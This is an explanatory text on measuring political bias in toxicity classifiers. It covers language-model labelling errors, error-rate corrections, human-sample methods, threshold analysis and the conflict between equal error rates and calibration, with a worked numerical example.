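The AUC formula gives that result when the input is yes-or-no flags, so the figures appear to depend on each service's threshold. The same would happen with a language model that answers only yes or no.

The study compared groups using pinned AUC, which mixes a group's comments with a sample from the whole dataset. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the metric's inventors later described pitfalls. One is that pinned AUC can differ between groups just because their base rates differ, which makes it a bad choice for political topics.

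### Language models as labellers

A language model could produce reference labels for 12,600 comments faster than people could by hand, but using those labels to judge whether another model is biased is risky, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

A model can have high overall agreement with people and still be politically biased. Suppose it matches human labels on 97% of comments, and half of the comments come from each side. If all of its mistakes are comments from the right wrongly flagged as offensive, it will overstate the right's rate of offensive comments by 6 percentage points.

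Yue and Vance found that a model that matches human judgments better can still lead to a worse conclusion. They compared several models on whether toxicity rises as replies get deeper in a discussion. When Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open model Gemma 3 flagged the same number of comments, Haiku's labels agreed better with those of crowd workers (kappa 0.31 against 0.26). But toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly in both Gemma's and the crowd's. This happened because Haiku was oversensitive to the word "you", which is more common in deep replies. A similar bias could distort a comparison between political sides.

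A correct overall rate can be misleading too. One of Kotte's models, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as people did. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the others as hateful, and the two kinds of error cancelled out. These errors might not cancel out in a different mix of tweets, such as those from one political side.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. The researchers had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, many about differences between groups. Judged against the results from human labels, the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models' labels about half the time. For some models, the rate of wrong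 conclusions was above 65% on tasks that involved classifying ideology.

The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The study also counts a conclusion as wrong whenever it switches between statistically significant and not significant, which a small change in the estimate can cause. Even so, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, the researchers could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had none according to human labels. Someone who wanted to find bias against either party could do the same, so evaluators should commit to a model and prompt before they see any results.

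Correcting for the model's error rates helps only if the evaluator measures those rates separately for each group. The usual method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, is the base-rate formula from the discussion of toxicity scores. When Yue and Vance applied it with one pair of error rates for all comments, it increased Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per level of reply. This happened because the formula then divides every difference between groups by the same number below 1, which enlarges false differences along with real ones.

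The choice of correction can greatly change the size of a result without changing its direction. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared toxicity in online communities polarised about AI with toxicity in general AI communities. In the general communities, its detector flagged 3.1% of a sample of posts, while people marked 1.8% as toxic. The odds ratio for toxicity between the two kinds of community was 11.1 after a Rogan-Gladen correction and 20.4 from the human labels alone.

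The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false discoveries to about 10%. But 100 labels are far too few to detect a gap of 5 points, and a method that detects few effects will also report few false ones. More elaborate methods combine a small human sample with a model's labels for everything else. In the same study's tests, these methods controlled false discoveries but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

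Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, is designed to get more from each human label. A model first scores every comment. People then label a random sample in which comments are more likely to be selected if they matter more to the comparison and are harder to predict. Each comment's probability of selection is known. Finally, the method uses the human labels to correct the model's predictions. In simulations, it was reliable with as few as 250 human labels, and its intervals were about a quarter narrower than those of an earlier method that used the same predictions. Yue and Vance tested it on reply depth and similar patterns. For political sides, it could estimate the difference in base rates directly. A false-positive rate would require estimating both the number of harmless comments that the classifier flagged and the total number of harmless comments.

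### Testing several thresholds

Gaps can depend on the threshold, so the evaluator should plot them across the range of thresholds a platform might use. When comparing classifiers, it also helps to set each one to flag the same share of comments. Otherwise a strict classifier may appear more biased just because it flags more comments overall.

An evaluator can estimate a threshold for language models that answer yes or no, even though none is visible. Fasching and Lelkes asked each model for a score and a verdict, then, for each target group, fitted a curve showing the chance of a "yes" at each score. The model's effective threshold is the score at which that chance passes 50%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it was close to zero for some slurs, so the models labelled nearly every sentence containing those slurs as hate speech. The same method could show whether a model needs a lower score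 to flag comments about guns than comments about defence.

Prompted models can also change their answers between runs. When Yue and Vance relabelled a sample in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's verdicts changed. Running the whole evaluation twice would show how much of a small gap comes from these changes.

### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

If a classifier wrongly flags more comments about guns than about defence, a platform could set a higher threshold for guns, but it would then miss more of the abuse there. The higher threshold would also conflict with calibration, another reasonable idea of fairness, which requires a score to mean the same thing on every topic. For example, if 80% of defence comments that score 0.8 are offensive, then 80% of gun comments that score 0.8 should be too.

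Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and is perfectly calibrated on both topics. The platform flags every comment that scores 0.8.

| | Guns | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Comments scoring 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, offensive | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Comments scoring 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, offensive | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
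| False-negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

Comments with the same score are equally likely to be offensive on both topics, but the classifier flags harmless gun comments more than three times as often as harmless defence comments. To equalise the false-positive rates, the platform would have to let through some gun comments that are just as likely to be offensive as the defence comments it flags.

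This isn't a peculiarity of the example. For any classifier with base rate b, if v is the share of flags that are correct, then

false-positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false-negative rate).

If two topics have the same v and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or catches nothing. A platform therefore has to choose between equal false-positive rates, which protect people who write harmless comments on heated topics, and equal calibration, which helps human reviewers by making a flag equally trustworthy on every topic.

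Topic-specific thresholds also do not correct the bias between sides in the worked example. Both topics have a false-positive rate of 12.5%, so a platform that wanted to equalise topics would not change the thresholds. Raising the threshold on party politics might narrow the gap between left and right, but it would let more abuse through from both.

Separate thresholds for each side could close the gap, but the platform would have to know every writer's politics and treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them. It would usually be better to find the feature that causes the gap, such as mild swearing or the word "you", and retrain the classifier or rewrite its prompt. The evaluator should then test the new version on comments that weren't used to develop the fix, since a fix can easily work only on the examples it was based on.
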